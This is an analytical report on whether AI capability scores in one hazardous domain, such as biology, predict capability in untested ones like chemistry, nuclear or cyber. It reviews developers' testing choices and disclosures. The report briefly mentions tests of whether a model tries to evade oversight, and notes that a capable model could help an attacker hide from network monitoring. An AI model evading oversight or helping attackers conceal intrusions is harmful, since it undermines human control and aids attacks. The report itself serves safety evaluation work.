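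The two correlations in the invented example are therefore both realistic. About 0.8 is typical of a mixed group of recent models, and about 0.5 may be closer to the truth among models of similar size or age. The narrower range of scores among similar models is enough to produce a gap of about this size. If the correlation is 0.8 in a wide group of models, and a researcher selects a narrower group whose scores in A are only half as spread out, the correlation in that group falls to about 0.55.

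The right figure to use depends on the decision. The pooled correlation is a reasonable guide to whether a new model is well beyond the models of two years ago in an untested domain, because the general trend is part of what the developer wants to know. But developers often want to compare a new model with the last one, or with a competitor's latest. The general trend helps little with these comparisons, and a developer who uses the pooled correlation for them will be too confident.

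The cause of the correlation is also disputed. Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on each ability to meet customers' demand for models that do many things. Existing benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

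If nobody is trying to improve models' capability in a hazardous domain, it would still rise along with everything else in the deep world, but in the contingent world it could lag far behind unless work on a legitimate neighbouring field happened to improve it. Epoch AI regards the Claude-specific component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they could not have seen in training, but notes that outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

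### Similar growth from very different levels

Scores in two domains can rise at the same rate while staying much higher in one domain than in the other. A correlation doesn't measure this gap, because it doesn't depend on the average of either set of scores.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, studied the level and growth of models' time horizons together. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks.

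The best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. These results are from early 2025, so the levels are out of date, but the comparison between domains is still useful. METR tracks newer models on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it still describes similar trends at different levels and expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

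A large difference in level can amount to a fairly short delay. If one domain is 50 times behind another and both double every four months, the lagging domain needs between five and six doublings, or a little under two years, to reach the other's current level. METR put computer use about two years behind. A developer who knew the size of the gap could predict roughly when the second domain would reach a threshold. But finding the gap requires at least one measurement in that domain, which developers lack for an untested hazard.

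METR's researchers consider the result for any one benchmark noisy, because many benchmarks had no measured human times and some had only an overall score for each model. They also suspect that benchmarks are easier than real work and that people tend to build them in areas where progress is likely. They did not study hazardous domains, and listed tests of laboratory protocols and of attacks on software only as possible future work.

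Scores on two benchmarks can also rise at different speeds when both depend on a single ability. Suppose that, in the statistical model behind the Capabilities Index, one imaginary benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and another has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 4. When an AI model's capability increases from 0.5 to 1.5, its score rises from 62% to 82% on the first benchmark and from 12% to 88% on the second. The two benchmarks rank every AI model identically, but anyone watching only the first would see steady progress and might miss the jump on the second. Epoch AI makes the same point about real benchmarks with steep curves, where a small gain in general capability produces a large gain in score.

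On a benchmark with a steep curve, scores in a hazardous domain could go from low to high in a single release. Developers could not foresee this from a good correlation with a tested domain unless they also knew the shape of the curve.

### Chemistry, biology and cybersecurity

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute contains the best public comparison of two hazardous domains. It covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology, on subjects such as laboratory techniques and experiment design, and kept them private. It compared models with experts who had PhDs or similar experience in each field. The experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology.

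In 2022, models scored about 40% below biology experts. By 2025, the best models scored about 60% above them. The institute describes chemistry as "quickly catching up", so scores rose in both fields, but biology was ahead. A developer who assumed that a model's lead over chemists was as large as its lead over biologists would have overestimated it.

Part of the difference may come from the experts' scores. A model that answered 60% of the questions correctly in both fields would be 58% ahead of the biologists but 25% ahead of the chemists. On questions about troubleshooting experiments, the biologists scored higher than the chemists, 44% to 38%. Every leading model the institute tested could beat the experts at troubleshooting, and the best scored almost 90% higher. A larger lead over experts in biology can therefore mean that a model knows more biology than chemistry, or that the biologists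 scored lower than the chemists.

WMDP allows a similar comparison without experts. All four models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* did better on WMDP's biology questions than on its chemistry questions. The chemistry questions may be harder, and four models are too few to establish a correlation. But the results show that a model's score in one section need not match its score in the other.

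Scores in cybersecurity rose over the same period. The UK AI Security Institute found that models completed about 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. Bryce Cai of SecureBio gives a more general impression in his 2025 talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, saying that trends in other domains "seem to be lining up with bio". These observations fit a general factor that raises scores in every domain, but they would also fit separate abilities that improved together because developers were working on programming and science at the same time.

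Comparisons between versions of one model are more revealing, because the developer and the general training method stay the same. While training Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic tested versions from different stages and found that some did better on CBRN tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. If general ability determined every score, the best version in one domain would also have been the best in the others. Small differences could be chance, but Anthropic took them seriously enough to give the people who decided on safeguards the highest score any version achieved on each test. This precaution makes sense when strengths vary, because a developer who tested only one version could underestimate what the same training can produce.

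### Disagreement within biology

Even within biology, different skills reached expert level at different times. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models first beat experts on open-ended biology questions in early 2024, on written troubleshooting in mid-2024, and on troubleshooting from photographs in mid-2025. A developer who assumed in early 2024 that expert knowledge implied expert help at the laboratory bench would have been more than a year too early for problems that require a photograph.

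In longer tasks, too, success at one step did not reliably predict success at the next. Models could find the DNA sequences needed for a common laboratory design task, even when the instructions didn't name them, but struggled to complete the design from start to finish.

The Claude Opus 4 card contains two small reversals. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on long virology tasks but worse on VCT, even though these two tests are about as closely related as any in the field. Claude Opus 4 scored 17 on a set of 33 questions about weapons knowledge, below the previous mark of 18, despite being the more capable model overall.

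The second reversal probably means very little. People graded the answers by hand, with low reliability, and when a model gets about half of 33 questions right, chance alone can easily move its score by three questions. The disagreement between the long tasks and VCT is more interesting because writing out a long plan is a different skill from judging every statement in a question correctly. An all-or-nothing mark can also fall even when a model knows slightly more.

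A newer model's scores were similarly uneven. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several sets of biology questions. It scored 52.0% on VCT, the highest result SecureBio had recorded. On World Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a few specialists have, it scored 53.2%, lower than three earlier OpenAI models. It also did well on agentic biology tasks but didn't set a record on any. A developer who had only the VCT result might have concluded that the model was the strongest at biology overall.

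Refusals make such rankings less certain. The three earlier OpenAI models refused about 16% of the World Class Bio questions, and SecureBio excluded those questions from their scores. If a model refuses the most sensitive questions and these are also the hardest, its score on the rest will be too high. Claude Opus 4's score was higher than GPT-5.5's on another SecureBio test, about practical work with high-risk pathogens, but the comparison is hardly fair because Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and its score covers only the rest.

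The clearest explanation for uneven results within biology is that models do better with well-documented methods than on unfamiliar problems. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports results on three agentic tasks. Two relied on well-documented laboratory methods, and models sometimes achieved perfect scores on them. Models did worse on the third, which had no published protocol and required a creative solution. Every model still beat the median of a group of PhD biologists on all three tasks.

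This suggests that a skill carries over more easily between two well-documented tasks than from a documented task to one where the model has to work out a new method. Whether a task is documented may matter more than whether it belongs to chemistry or biology. A model that can apply published methods in biology may be able to do the same in chemistry, but still be much weaker at original work in both. With only three tasks, though, it is hard to separate the effect of documentation from other differences in difficulty.

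### Saturated tests and shared formats

Saturated tests can make two domains look less related than they are. If five models all score between 95% and 97% in domain A, the differences between them mostly come from chance and faulty questions. Their ranking in A will then be almost unrelated to their ranking in B, even if both domains depend on the same ability. Cai says that many biology tests are nearly saturated, and Zhu cites a review that found the same for almost half of 60 benchmarks.

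A saturated test also gives only a minimum for the model's ability, which can lead developers to underestimate the risk elsewhere. Suppose the test in the invented example cannot measure anything above +1.5, and a model gets the top score. Its true level in A could be +1.5 or higher. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance that it is over the threshold in B is then about 0.79, compared with 0.63 if its true level were exactly +1.5. The developer should therefore be more worried by a score at the ceiling than by the same score on a test that can measure higher levels.

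Shared formats, by contrast, make domains look more closely related. The biology and chemistry sections of WMDP are both multiple-choice, so a model that is good at eliminating wrong answers scores higher on both. SecureBio modelled its tests of molecular biology and of high-risk pathogens on VCT. SecureBio's three agentic tasks all required programming, which was also where the human experts fell furthest behind, so high scores on all three could reflect skill in coding as well as biology. The UK AI Security Institute used other language models to mark answers to its troubleshooting questions in both chemistry and biology. If those models give higher marks to a certain style, a model that writes in that style will do well in both.

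In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring each psychological trait by more than one method, which helps show whether scores agree because the traits are related or because the tests share a format. For AI models, this would mean testing both chemistry and biology with, for example, multiple-choice questions and long practical tasks. If models' multiple-choice scores in the two fields agree closely, but their multiple-choice scores in biology predict their practical scores in chemistry poorly, the agreement comes largely from the format. The correlation between different formats is more useful for cross-domain inference, because developers usually have a written test in one domain and want to know how much practical help a model could give in another.

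## How developers choose which domains to test

A developer has to infer the capabilities it does not test. Anthropic has explained its testing choices for a series of models released between May 2025 and September 2026. It tested biology more heavily than chemistry throughout, but its methods and reasons changed. Some of those reasons are unrelated to cross-domain inference, which affects what anyone can conclude about a domain it did not test.

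### Anthropic's tests in biology and chemistry

Anthropic's capability threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the nine kinds of "CBRN evaluations" listed in its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were all biological. The company ran no chemical tests of its own, "in favor of prioritizing biological risks". For chemistry it drew on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, and for nuclear and radiological risks it relied on a US government agency.

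The next few cards follow the same pattern. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic listed only biological results under the CBRN heading. For Opus 4.5, it included sections on chemical and nuclear risks but listed CBRN results only under biology. By February 2026, when it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic was running more trials with people, but these were also biological, including one on creative biology and one on virology protocols.

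Chemists were testing Anthropic's models by April 2026. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes red-teaming by two experts in defence against chemical weapons. They found that the model sped up their work but did not produce novel insights, which was similar to the findings in biology.

Anthropic used these findings a month later to judge a different model. It released Opus 4.8 in May 2026 without chemical red-teaming, and inferred the chemical risk in three steps:

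1. The chemists had found that Mythos Preview could save an attacker time by bringing together published research, but that it sometimes made careless errors that would lead to failure.
2. Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview, either on the automated biology tests or on a test of organic chemistry.
3. The chemical risk from Opus 4.8 was therefore, in the words of Anthropic, "bounded by these prior findings".

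This is a modest use of cross-domain inference. Anthropic used biology scores to argue that Opus 4.8 was no better at chemistry than a model chemists had already examined, not to estimate how good it was. The scores mostly support that ranking. Opus 4.8 scored lower than the other model on both long virology tasks, on all five versions of the test about a virus's outer shell, and on VCT (47% against 57%), but higher on one of the four measures in the RNA test.

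The argument has two weak points. First, scores in different domains tend to agree least among models of similar age, so a small lead in biology is uncertain evidence of a lead in chemistry. The organic chemistry test partly makes up for this because it measures chemical skill directly, although it does not measure help with weapons. Second, the limit depends on the quality of the original red-teaming. If the chemists failed to bring out Mythos Preview's best work, Anthropic would have underestimated the risk from both models.

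Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was more capable than any earlier Claude model, so Anthropic could not use a stronger model as an upper bound on its risk. This time it brought in people to test the model in both chemistry and biology. Besides expert red-teaming, it ran an uplift trial on novel chemical weapons in which seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet, each working alone. The biological trial had five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models.

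The chemists with the model did significantly better than the control group, and several judged that it supplied expertise they lacked. Anthropic describes the overall uplift as moderate. The control group had only three people, so one unusually strong or weak chemist could have changed the result substantially. The trial and the red-teaming also showed that the model made errors in calculating chemical quantities, another weakness that a biology test would probably not reveal.

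For Opus 5, in July 2026, Anthropic went back to automated tests, all of them biological. The argument it had used for Opus 4.8 was harder to make, because Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on these tests and sometimes better. Anthropic relied instead on other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger, such as the protein-design project that Opus 5 failed to finish. The card includes a test of organic chemistry in a chapter on general capabilities, but Anthropic does not mention it in the passage on chemical risk or set out an argument about Opus 5 and chemical weapons.

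In September, Anthropic again asked chemists to test its strongest model, Mythos 5.1. The three chemists disagreed sharply, and Anthropic does not report a new chemical uplift trial. It ran the same five automated tests as before, all of them in biology.

In 2026, chemists tested Anthropic's most capable models, the Mythos models, but not Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. This follows from the kinds of test available. Anthropic can test biology with or without human participants, but its only tests of help with chemical weapons require people. When it decides that a model does not justify the effort of human testing, it can still run several biology tests but none on chemical weapons. Chemistry then goes untested, even if nobody has considered whether it is safe to leave out.

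### Tests run by governments

A developer can also have someone else test a domain. Since February 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. To protect secret information, the NNSA gives Anthropic only summary measures and guidance. Anthropic uses these to develop safeguards with the NNSA but does not publish the results.

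This arrangement makes sense for nuclear weapons. Much of what an evaluator needs to know is secret, so a private company could not write a good test or recognise a dangerous answer, but government specialists can do both. The drawback is that outsiders learn only that somebody tested the models, and Anthropic learns little about which questions the models got right.

Secrecy also deprives outside researchers of evidence about cross-domain inference. If the NNSA has tested several Claude models, someone with access to its scores could check whether the models' nuclear and biology scores rise together. Such direct evidence about two hazardous domains is much scarcer than evidence about mathematics and programming.

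Anthropic is vaguer about the chemical work in 2025. It says that "chemical risk analysis" by the British and American institutes informed its views, but not whether they tested Opus 4 in chemistry, what tests they used or what they found. The British institute could have run such tests, since it has hundreds of private chemistry questions. But the analysis may have covered only chemical threats in general or earlier models, which would reveal much less about Opus 4 than a test of the model itself.

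The division of work had changed by July 2026. The UK institute's tests of Opus 5 that Anthropic reports cover cyberattacks and the model's own behaviour, such as whether it tries to evade oversight. An outside partner may therefore test a domain for one model and not for the next, so readers have to check each model's card to see what the partner tested.

### Reasons for putting biology first

Anthropic gave few reasons in May 2025 for concentrating on biology. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* explains the choice more fully, and the main reason is the size of the possible harm. Some biological agents could cause a pandemic, so the expected harm is large even if very few people attempt an attack. The company cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. It thinks chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic damage, which would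 give the authorities chances to detect them first.

A developer that can run only one set of tests should usually start with the domain where the worst outcome is most severe. That is enough to justify testing biology first, even if a model's skill in biology indicates nothing about its skill in chemistry. But the severity of the possible harm does not indicate how capable a model is, so a developer that skips chemistry for this reason has accepted that it does not know whether the model's chemical capability is low.

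The severity of biological harm is a stronger reason to run a first biology test than a tenth, because a test's value depends on both the harm at stake and the chance that the result will change a decision. Suppose the worst biological outcome is ten times as bad as the worst chemical one, and we score them 100 and 10. If a first test in either field has a 20% chance of changing the developer's safeguards, the biology test is worth 20 and the chemistry test 2. Once the developer has decided to protect the model against biological misuse, another biology test might have only a 1% chance of changing anything. It is then worth 1, so a first chemistry test is the better choice. These numbers are invented, but they show that a large difference in severity does not justify spending the whole budget on one field.

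Anthropic's second reason is that attackers face different obstacles in different domains. Until early 2026 it referred to CBRN risks, but in the *Risk Report* it limited its assessment to chemical and biological weapons. It believes that knowledge can speed up the development of these weapons much more than the development of nuclear or radiological weapons, for which the main obstacle is access to materials. Anthropic says it still works with the Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

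This reason also concerns attackers rather than the model. Anthropic could believe that Claude knows a great deal of nuclear physics and still expect Claude's advice to make little difference to someone without the materials. The argument depends on the materials remaining hard to obtain and on the model being unable to help someone obtain them. Both conditions have to be judged separately for each hazard.

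Cost is a third stated reason. Anthropic runs uplift trials, which use human participants, when the result might change a decision, and the models that meet this condition changed during 2026. In February, the company said that it reserved these expensive trials for models below the frontier, meaning those weaker than its best. It already gave strong safeguards to every model as capable as Opus 4, so the open question was whether a weaker model could do without them. By the summer, the open question was whether its strongest models had reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, and in July Anthropic said that it might omit the trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

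Under either policy, a joint threshold reduces the incentive to test chemistry. If a model's biology capability alone puts it in the CB-1 category, a chemistry test cannot change the category, though it could still show which chemical safeguards the model needs. The chemistry result affects the category only when the developer wants to say that a model is below a threshold.

Even a joint threshold for chemical and biological weapons may be mostly biological in practice, because of the scale of harm it requires. Anthropic's novel-weapons category in the *Risk Report* covers weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and its card for Opus 4.8 refers to consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of the pandemic. If chemical attacks rarely reach that scale, as Anthropic believes, few chemical weapons would count. However, the company's trial on novel chemical weapons suggests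 that it thinks some could meet the threshold.

#### Reasons that readers have to supply

Anthropic probably tests biology more partly because more biology tests exist, though it does not give this as a reason. SecureBio and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop Anthropic's long virology tasks. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics provided the RNA and virus-shell tests. SecureBio's VCT is available to the major developers through the Frontier Model Forum. A developer that wanted equally good chemistry tests might have to pay for new ones, recruit chemists to take them and wait for the results.

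Cybersecurity offers some support for this explanation. Cyberattack is not one of the four main categories of catastrophic risk in the *Risk Report*, yet Anthropic ran five automated cyber tests on Opus 5, as many as it ran in biology, and none on chemical weapons. We would not expect this if worst-case harm alone determined the number of tests. Cyber tests are comparatively easy to automate because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice system worked. But cyber misuse is also common, which gives Anthropic another reason to study it, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

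A developer's choice of advisers may reinforce its choice of tests. Anthropic says it formed its views on chemical and biological threats by consulting experts, including staff of Deloitte and SecureBio. Both organisations had also helped build or run its biology tests. SecureBio works on biological risks, and a company that took more advice from chemists might have heard a stronger case for testing chemistry. The advice Anthropic received may well be right, however, since pandemics are an obvious danger and biosecurity specialists know a lot about them.

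Anthropic partly explains its reliance on partners by their expertise. It says that its work with the NNSA combines the industry's knowledge of AI with the government's knowledge of nuclear matters. The only reason it gives for relying on others in chemistry is that it prioritizes biology.

The remaining possible reason is that skill transfers, so biology tests also provide information about chemistry. Anthropic makes this argument explicitly for Opus 4.8, where it combines the biology scores with a chemistry test and earlier red-teaming. The 2025 card for Opus 4 does not claim that biology tests can stand in for chemical ones.

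A developer's reason for skipping a domain affects what it should do next. A company that skips chemistry because the possible harm is smaller can leave open how capable its model is in chemistry. But if it skips chemistry because it believes that skill transfers between the fields, it should treat a high biology score as a warning about chemistry, and test both fields in some models to check that belief. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 served as such a check, whether or not that was their purpose. The chemists' ratings were somewhat higher than the biologists' median, which suggests that it would have been wrong to assume Mythos 5 was less helpful in chemistry than in biology.

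### AI research as a proxy for other research

Anthropic makes a similar inference outside weapons testing. One of its thresholds concerns models that could automate scientific and technical research, or dramatically speed it up, in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic uses AI research, which it calls "the domain we understand best", as an "early proxy" for the other fields, and does not test models' ability to run a research programme in each one.

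According to the *Risk Report*, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would show that the model was not equivalent to a junior researcher, so this test could no longer rule that out. The company then surveyed 16 of its technical staff. None thought it more likely than not that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said it could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic concluded that the model was far from automating research in AI or any other key field.

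Here Anthropic infers from what a model cannot do in one domain, which is usually weak evidence about another. The inference is much stronger if the tested domain is the one in which models are likely to succeed first. There is good reason to think AI research is that domain, since most experiments run on computers, the results are often easy to score, and developers put much effort into improving models' programming. Anthropic's staff also use the models in their research every day, so they should notice quickly if a model can do their jobs. Robotics and energy research require physical experiments, which a language model cannot speed up so easily.

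However, a model can speed up work in another field without being able to automate AI research. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its research staff and had not doubled the pace of the company's AI progress. But it also said the model might now be able to substitute for world-class experts in a few areas relevant to chemical and biological weapons. In the crop-protection exercise, teams took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools.

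This comparison is tentative because the 72.5 days is an estimate, the teams planned experiments without running them, and planning is only part of research. But if the estimate is anywhere near correct, Mythos 5 saved far more time on this biology task than it had so far saved on AI research as a whole. AI research may be the first field to be fully automated, even if another field is the first to see an important task become much faster. Anthropic's threshold covers both possibilities, but its proxy is better suited to full automation.

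Anthropic's separate biology tests could reveal such a change, but in energy or robotics the company would have to notice it some other way. The proxy, a model's ability to automate AI research, is also becoming harder to assess. By September 2026, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before, because models had reached the top of its most concrete research tests and it saw early signs that AI progress might be accelerating. If it becomes unsure whether a model can automate AI research, it will also be unsure about every field for which it uses that ability as a proxy.

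### What other developers do

OpenAI also has a single category for biological and chemical risks, while Google DeepMind has one capability level for all four CBRN domains. A fixed set of tests leaves more of a wider category uncovered. A developer that tested only virology would leave chemical risks unmeasured in OpenAI's category, and chemical, radiological and nuclear risks unmeasured in Google DeepMind's.

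Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* has a heading for chemical and biological risk, but the domains Meta assesses under it are biological. The report also includes chemistry scores from the WMDP benchmark, which measure knowledge rather than practical help. Meta therefore tested chemistry less thoroughly than the heading implies, though it did some chemistry testing that the list of domains leaves out.

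Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* treats chemical risk as a separate category, but the company tested chemistry less thoroughly than biology. Separate categories therefore do not guarantee equal effort, but they make the difference visible because the developer has to report something under the chemical heading.

Microsoft first screens models with benchmarks of general ability, then looks more closely at the hazardous capabilities of those that score high enough. A company can apply this kind of screen to every model at low cost. The screen also covers hazards for which nobody has written a test, as long as they depend on general ability.

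The share of dangerous models that such a screen misses depends on the correlation between general ability and the hazardous capability. In the earlier invented example, a model was dangerous if it scored at least +1 in the hazardous domain. If the developer looks closely only at models with above-average general scores, the screen misses about 4% of dangerous models when the correlation is 0.8 and about 20% when it is 0.5. The developer could miss fewer by lowering the cutoff, but would then have to examine more models.

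A general screen is most likely to miss a model that is unusually strong in one hazardous field, and biology tests would miss a chemistry specialist in the same way. Microsoft's method and Anthropic's inference for Opus 4.8 therefore share this weakness, although Anthropic used more closely related evidence. General benchmarks are a sensible way to decide which models to test first, but a poor reason to stop testing a model trained for specialised scientific work.

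### What readers can learn from a published report

STREAM, a standard published in 2025, sets out what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests. They should explain what each test measures and how that relates to a threat, and give an example question or task. The disclosure should also cover how they marked the answers, which version of the model they tested and how they tried to bring out its abilities. Developers should report the scores with some measure of uncertainty, compare them with human performance where possible, and explain how the results led to their conclusions.

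A developer who followed STREAM's rules would make it fairly easy to see which domains it had measured, because it would explain what each test measures. Readers could identify a virology test whatever heading it appeared under. But STREAM is a standard for reporting tests and does not specify which domains to test, so a company could describe its biology tests perfectly without having run any chemistry tests.

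Anthropic's biology tests come fairly close to meeting the standard. For the RNA test of Opus 5, Anthropic explains the task and its relevance, the resources the model had, the number of attempts and the human results used for comparison. Its chemical results are much less detailed. For the uplift trial of Mythos 5, Anthropic gives the size of each group but no average score for either, so readers cannot calculate the uplift or judge how uncertain it is. For Mythos 5.1, it improved on this by publishing the scale experts used for their ratings.

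Headings don't reliably show what a developer measured. A table in Anthropic's *Risk Report* summarises tests of "chemical and biological weapons capabilities" for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4, but every test in it is biological. Elsewhere, the report says evaluations show that Opus 4.6 has high levels of knowledge in both biology and chemistry. That may be true, but the tests in the table support only the claim about biology.

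Anthropic could have avoided the problem by marking where it used biology in place of chemistry, as it does in the same table when it uses one model's result to judge another. Several scores in the column for Opus 4.6 come from other models, because Anthropic had not repeated a test or because another model had done better. The uplift result, for example, comes from Opus 4. Anthropic marks each of these substitutions so that readers can see them.

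Conclusions can mislead in the same way. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the joint CB-2 threshold, and its closing explanation is that the model's weaknesses limit its use in research on novel biological weapons. Many of these weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgement, would presumably affect chemical research too, but Anthropic does not say so, even though chemists had tested the model.

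A developer could remove most of this uncertainty by listing each domain alongside the basis for its judgement. For Claude Opus 5, such a list might look like this:

| Domain | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Five automated tests and a comparison with Mythos 5 |
| Chemical weapons | No dedicated test; a comparison with Mythos 5, which chemists had tested |
| Cyberattack | Five automated tests, and practice attacks run by the UK AI Security Institute |
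| AI research | Research tasks, experience of using the model and measures of the pace of progress |
| Research in energy, robotics and weapons | Inference from AI research |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Outside the joint chemical and biological thresholds |

Readers cannot always tell whether a developer has left a domain untested or has withheld the results. A developer can say that it tested a domain without revealing any questions or scores, as Anthropic did for nuclear risks in 2025. If a developer says nothing about a domain, readers have no good reason to assume that it tested the domain secretly.

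## How differences between hazards break the inference

A model can use the same skills in two fields and still be far more dangerous in one, because attackers in the less dangerous one may already have those skills, or some other obstacle may stop them. Chemistry and biology are a useful comparison because developers group them together for their similarities, but their differences can make that grouping misleading.

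### The case for testing chemistry separately

Chemists and biologists share many techniques, and both depend on practical judgement that people seldom write down. Toxins and medicines belong to both fields. Developers can therefore sensibly use the same testing software, marking methods and security arrangements for both. The case for separate chemical tests is compatible with this sharing because it concerns what the tests measure.

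Some biological agents can multiply and spread after release, so a small quantity can cause harm far from where it started. Chemicals can drift through air or water but do not reproduce, so the quantity an attacker makes and releases limits the harm. That limit is higher for chemicals that are dangerous in tiny doses, but an attacker usually still has to make more to harm more people.

In chemistry, scaling up production is a separate skill from making a substance in a laboratory. A model that can plan how to make a few milligrams may be little help with making industrial quantities, and the experts who used Claude Mythos 5 to plan chemical work found this weakness. A biology test is unlikely to reveal it, because the worst biological scenarios depend more on what happens after release than on the quantity made.

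Tests built around named substances can miss chemical capability. Biologists can often organise a test around a particular organism or toxin. In chemistry, the danger also depends on how someone makes a substance, in what quantity and for what purpose, and changing any of these can turn a routine task into a hazardous one. A test of what a model knows about 500 dangerous chemicals would not show whether it can plan a synthesis, work out why one failed or improve the process. A model with those abilities could apply them to substances the test leaves out.

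This is an argument for testing skills instead of facts. Testing skills would improve biology tests too, since biologists can also design things that no list contains. It matters more in chemistry at present because the main public chemistry test, the chemistry section of WMDP, measures only knowledge.

The two fields also use different kinds of data. A biologist may need to recognise an unhealthy cell under a microscope, while a chemist may need to identify a compound from a spectrum, a chart of how it responds to light or some other probe. A model could be good at one and poor at the other. Mythos 5's trouble with the standard notation for molecules was this kind of weakness. If biologists design most of the tests for both fields, they will include the problems they know best, such as how organisms replicate and spread, and may leave out problems that only chemists face.

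One objection is that biology should still come first because a pandemic could do far more damage than a chemical attack. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) makes this argument and adds that materials and equipment for biological work have become cheaper and easier to get, so obtaining them is less of a barrier than it used to be.

Supporters of separate chemical tests argue that chemistry requires its own skills and has its own ways of failing, which developers will overlook if they treat it as a branch of biology. This could be true even if the worst chemical attack were a thousand times less harmful than the worst pandemic.

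The case for separate testing is based on how the two fields work, so it is less clear how much such testing would find. A model might be about as good at the specifically chemical skills as at the biological ones. Experts rated Mythos 5 fairly similarly in the two fields, but Anthropic could not have known that without asking chemists.

### What limits an attacker in each field

Chemistry and biology are more similar to each other than either is to nuclear weapons or cyberattack. The table compares all four by what tends to limit an attacker. The entries are generalisations with many exceptions.

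| Limiting factor | Chemical | Biological | Nuclear | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Important | Important | Important, but seldom the main barrier | Often the main barrier |
| Hands-on skill | Important | Important | Important, across a large workforce | Minor |
| Materials | More harm usually requires more material | Less closely tied to the scale of harm | The main barrier | Minor |
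| Equipment | Demands grow with quantity | A working laboratory | Industrial facilities | Mostly ordinary computers |
| Scale | Limited by the quantity made | Some agents multiply after release | Limited by materials | Software costs little to copy |
| Secrecy | Harder as production grows | Hard for someone who has to set up a laboratory | Very hard | Mainly a matter of technical skill |
| Speed of feedback | Moderate | Often slow | Very slow | Fast |

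A model mostly supplies information, so it makes the largest difference where information is scarce. It adds much less in nuclear work, where the main barrier is materials. In cyberattack, nearly all the work happens on computers, and an AI agent can carry out the steps, not just describe them. A realistic cyber test therefore comes close to measuring the ability to carry out an attack, while a written test in chemistry or biology covers only the desk work.

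These differences can lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate risk. An improvement from good advice to excellent advice could matter a great deal in cyberattack and hardly at all in nuclear work. A developer would greatly underestimate cyber risk by judging it from how little the best models had changed the nuclear threat.

#### Speed of feedback

Fast feedback makes weak skills more useful, because a person or a model can try something, see whether it worked and try again. OpenAI observes that AI has made its most visible progress in fields such as mathematics and theoretical physics, where people can check ideas rigorously without physical experiments. Most advances in biology, however, depend on laboratory work. Attacks on software resemble mathematics because an attacker can often find out within minutes whether an attempt succeeded.

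When experiments are slow, choosing the right one matters more, and models seem to be weak at this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five leading AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw the records the laboratory had at the time and had to choose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had trouble applying it.

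The benchmark is small, and each agent attempted each task only once. The criteria also treat the laboratory's own decision as the right one, although a different experiment might have worked as well. Still, the result suggests that a model may pass a written test and yet waste weeks of a user's time in a field with slow feedback.

Real laboratory evidence is also messier than the evidence in most tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, so they may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary work. A test made from clean, published results would exaggerate how well a model's skill carries over to any field where people have to interpret ambiguous results.

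#### Equipment, secrecy and hands-on skill

How much equipment matters depends on the attacker. Ho and Berg quote virology experts who describe suitable laboratories as expensive to assemble and "difficult to acquire without being noticed". They also give the counter-argument that many people already have access to such facilities. Those people may lack only advice, so the same model could increase the danger from them much more than the danger from an outsider.

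Avoiding detection is a more technical problem in a cyberattack than in making a physical weapon. Someone making a physical weapon has to hide purchases, premises and waste, and a model's technical skill does little to help hide them. An attacker inside a computer network has to hide activity from monitoring software, which is a technical task like the rest of the attack, so a model that is good at the other steps may well be good at this one too.

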